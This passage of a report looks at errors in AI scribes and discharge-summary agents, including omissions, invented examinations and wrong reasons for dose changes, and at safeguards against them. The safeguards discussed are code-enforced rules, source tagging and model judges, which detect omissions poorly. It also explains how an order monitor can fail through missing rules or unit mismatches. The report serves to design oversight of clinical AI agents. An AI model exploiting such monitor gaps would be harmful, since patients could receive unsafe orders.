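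A note can also give the wrong reason for a correct action. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a model wrote that a clinician had increased the dose of a patient's diabetes drug because the diabetes was getting worse. The clinician had actually increased it because the patient was tolerating the starting dose, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test. A later reader might add a second drug that the patient doesn't need.

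Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, measured how common such errors are in notes that three commercial AI scribes drafted from consultations. They put 142 recorded or scripted consultations through the products and obtained 565 notes. Language models proposed errors, and two models then tried to refute each one. At least one proposed error survived in 31.3% of the notes. Two of the products recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one of these consultations, the clinician said they couldn't examine the patient, but the note still had an examination section describing a rash.

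A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 sampled errors, and an outside clinician upheld 12 of 12. But the error rate depends heavily on the review standard. When Fox and colleagues replaced the strict review instruction with a lenient one, the same model accepted 79.0% of proposed errors, up from 9.3%. The products also had no access to patient records, which would have prevented some invented identities and dates. The share of faulty notes falls to 24.8% when those errors are excluded.

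A hospital can make notes easier to check by putting important facts in separate fields. For example, if a visit is recorded as a telephone call, code can reject any text in the note's separate examination section. For facts that must stay in prose, a hospital could use the method PhysicianBench's grading code uses to check a stroke-risk score in an agent's note. The code calculates the score from the patient's age, sex and coded diagnoses, then compares it with the score a model finds in the note. The same method could check doses and laboratory values, although the model might sometimes extract the wrong number.

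Other sentences need a link to their source. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* describes a summariser that tags each new statement with the note it came from, then runs a final check for unsupported claims. A clinician who doubts the word "severe" can follow the tag to the original note. The tag doesn't prove the summary matches that note, so someone still has to compare them.

### What the agent leaves out

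A monitor that checks requests one at a time can't detect a missing one, such as the follow-up blood test after a potassium order. In the adrenal case, the agent's plan included an urgent cardiology referral that it never placed.

Omissions were also the most common error in a hospital pilot. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes MedAgentBrief, a tool that drafts summaries of hospital stays from physicians' notes. For ten weeks in 2025, 11 physicians on a 24-bed unit received drafts by email each morning and could edit or ignore them. They used the tool's text for 57% of 384 discharges. JAMA Network Open published the results in May 2026.

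The physicians gave feedback on 100 summaries. They found omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations (invented facts) in 2. They judged that 88 of the unedited summaries had no potential for harm, 11 could cause mild harm and one was likely to cause moderate harm. (Stanford's article gives 21 for mild harm, but that would bring the total to 110.)

The summary with the worst rating correctly stated that the patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It didn't mention that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of treatment and was taking the oral drug to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Two independent investigators later judged that the summary posed no risk.

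According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, the researchers found that the omissions didn't change immediate care decisions and that physicians could identify them during review. This is reassuring only about the omissions physicians noticed, because the study couldn't count any they missed. The 100 ratings cover only about a quarter of the discharges, and 88 of the ratings were for summaries physicians had chosen to use.

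Physicians also leave things out of discharge summaries. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, 22 physicians compared summaries written by physicians and by a language model for 100 hospital stays, without knowing which were which. Healthcare Innovation reports that the model's summaries contained more omissions and inaccuracies, but that the physicians' summaries were just as likely to contain hallucinations. The reviewers rated the two equally for overall quality.

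An omission from a medication list can be more serious. In *Serialisation Strategy Matters*, Pator (2026) asked five openly available models to list the active drugs of 200 synthetic patients. One model produced no usable lists. The other four were generally more likely to miss an active drug than to list a wrong one. When Mistral-7B read raw FHIR data, an average of 89% of the drugs it listed were correct, but it found only 67% of the active drugs. The smaller models had more trouble with patients who took more than about seven to ten drugs. The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, produced a perfect list for 196 of the 200 patients. A hospital doesn't need a model for this task, though, because ordinary code can select every order with the status "active".

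A second model is a poor safeguard against omissions unless it has a list to work from. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error, then asked model judges to score them. Across eight designs, the judges scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs with added or altered facts, but in only 50% to 63% of pairs with omissions, where guessing would achieve 50%. Rewording the prompt or combining several votes didn't produce useful detection of omissions.

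The judges improved when they first listed the facts in the consultation transcript, then looked for each one in the note. One version found 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. Another found 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. If those rates held for 1,000 notes, 250 of them with omissions, the second version would find about 92 of the 250, miss 158, and wrongly flag about 47 complete notes.

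The same approach works better when the hospital knows in advance what the record should contain. At the end of a potassium task, code can look for the follow-up test and alert a clinician if it's missing. It can also compare the orders in the agent's plan with those in the record, if the agent lists them in a structured form. Pator cites a discharge-planning system in which ordinary code checked a model's plan for missing tasks. Repeated checking and improvement raised the plan's coverage of required tasks from 32% to 86%. These figures measure whether the plan mentioned each task, not whether anyone carried it out.

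### Rules that are missing, mistaken or impossible to write

A hospital may add a new drug to its catalogue before anyone sets a dose limit for it. If the monitor allows whatever no rule forbids, the agent can order any amount of it. The monitor should instead hold orders for drugs that have no dose limit.

A mistaken rule is harder to notice because it appears to work. Suppose the monitor blocks potassium when creatinine is above 130 µmol/L (about 1.5 mg/dL). The hospital then connects a second laboratory that reports in mg/dL. A patient with severe kidney failure has a result of 4.0 mg/dL, or about 354 µmol/L. If the monitor compares only the numbers, it allows the order because 4.0 is below 130. It will do the same for every patient tested by that laboratory, however high their creatinine is.

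The immediate fix is to check the unit as well as the number. More generally, a pharmacist should review each rule, and engineers should test it on patients for whom the right answer is known, including some whose orders the rule must block. The engineers should repeat these tests whenever a data source changes. The hospital can also track how often each rule blocks an order, and it should investigate if the kidney rule suddenly stops blocking any.

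Some requirements can't be turned into code. In the study by Hong and colleagues, these made up 40% of the rules for a medical record agent. One example is a requirement to record everything clinically important. Fox and colleagues found that two leading models barely agreed on which details were important, scoring 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With written grading criteria, agreement between two models rose to 0.66, although that comparison also used different models and more items.

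Written criteria can therefore help graders apply a vague requirement more consistently, but they don't make the check deterministic. For some of its grading, PhysicianBench gives a model a list of the elements that a note must contain, and the model decides whether the note passes, partly passes or fails. In a hospital, a model with such a list could hold a doubtful note for a clinician to decide on.

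### Does stopping some errors help reviewers catch the rest?

The strongest reply to these concerns is that the limits can help without stopping every harmful write. If code blocks whole classes of bad writes, reviewers have fewer to find and can give each one more attention.

The example in the table, whose numbers are all invented, supports part of this argument. Suppose an agent drafts 50 wrong entries, and code could stop 30 of them, such as tenfold doses. Reviewers would miss 10% of those 30 and 60% of the other 20, which are subtler.

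| Situation | Missed, errors code could stop | Missed, other errors | Wrong entries that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3 of 30 | 12 of 20 | 15 |
| Rules, reviewers work as before | 0 | 12 of 20 | 12 |
| Rules, reviewers spend longer on each draft | 0 | 8 of 20 | 8 |
| Rules, reviewers become less careful | 0 | 15 of 20 | 15 |

The rules stop 60% of errors but reduce wrong entries by only 20% if reviewers work as before, because reviewers would have caught most of the obvious errors anyway. The benefit grows if reviewers use the time they save to check more carefully, and disappears if they start to trust the drafts too much.

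There is good evidence that rules enforced in code can remove whole classes of errors, but none of the studies described here compares reviewers' work with and without such rules. Evidence is mixed on whether the remaining errors are harder to find. Ghafouri's model judges caught nearly all wrong-patient errors but only about half of misquoted values. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as objective errors.

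The Stanford pilot gives some reason to doubt that reviewers would spend the saved time on checking. Physicians thought the tool saved them more than ten minutes per summary, but computer logs showed savings of three minutes at most. According to the researchers, physicians overestimated the savings because correcting a draft felt like less work than writing one. The pilot didn't measure whether physicians who felt that way checked the drafts more closely or less.

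The reply is more convincing for errors that are both severe and easy to define. A rule against tenfold doses works as well at the end of a night shift as at the start, and because such errors are severe, even a small reduction in wrong entries could prevent serious injuries. The rule does not protect a patient with failing kidneys whose 30 mEq order looks routine to a tired reviewer. To find out whether the rules help with those orders, a hospital could add omissions and unsuitable doses to its reviewers' practice queue, then compare how many they catch when the queue also contains obvious errors and when it doesn't.
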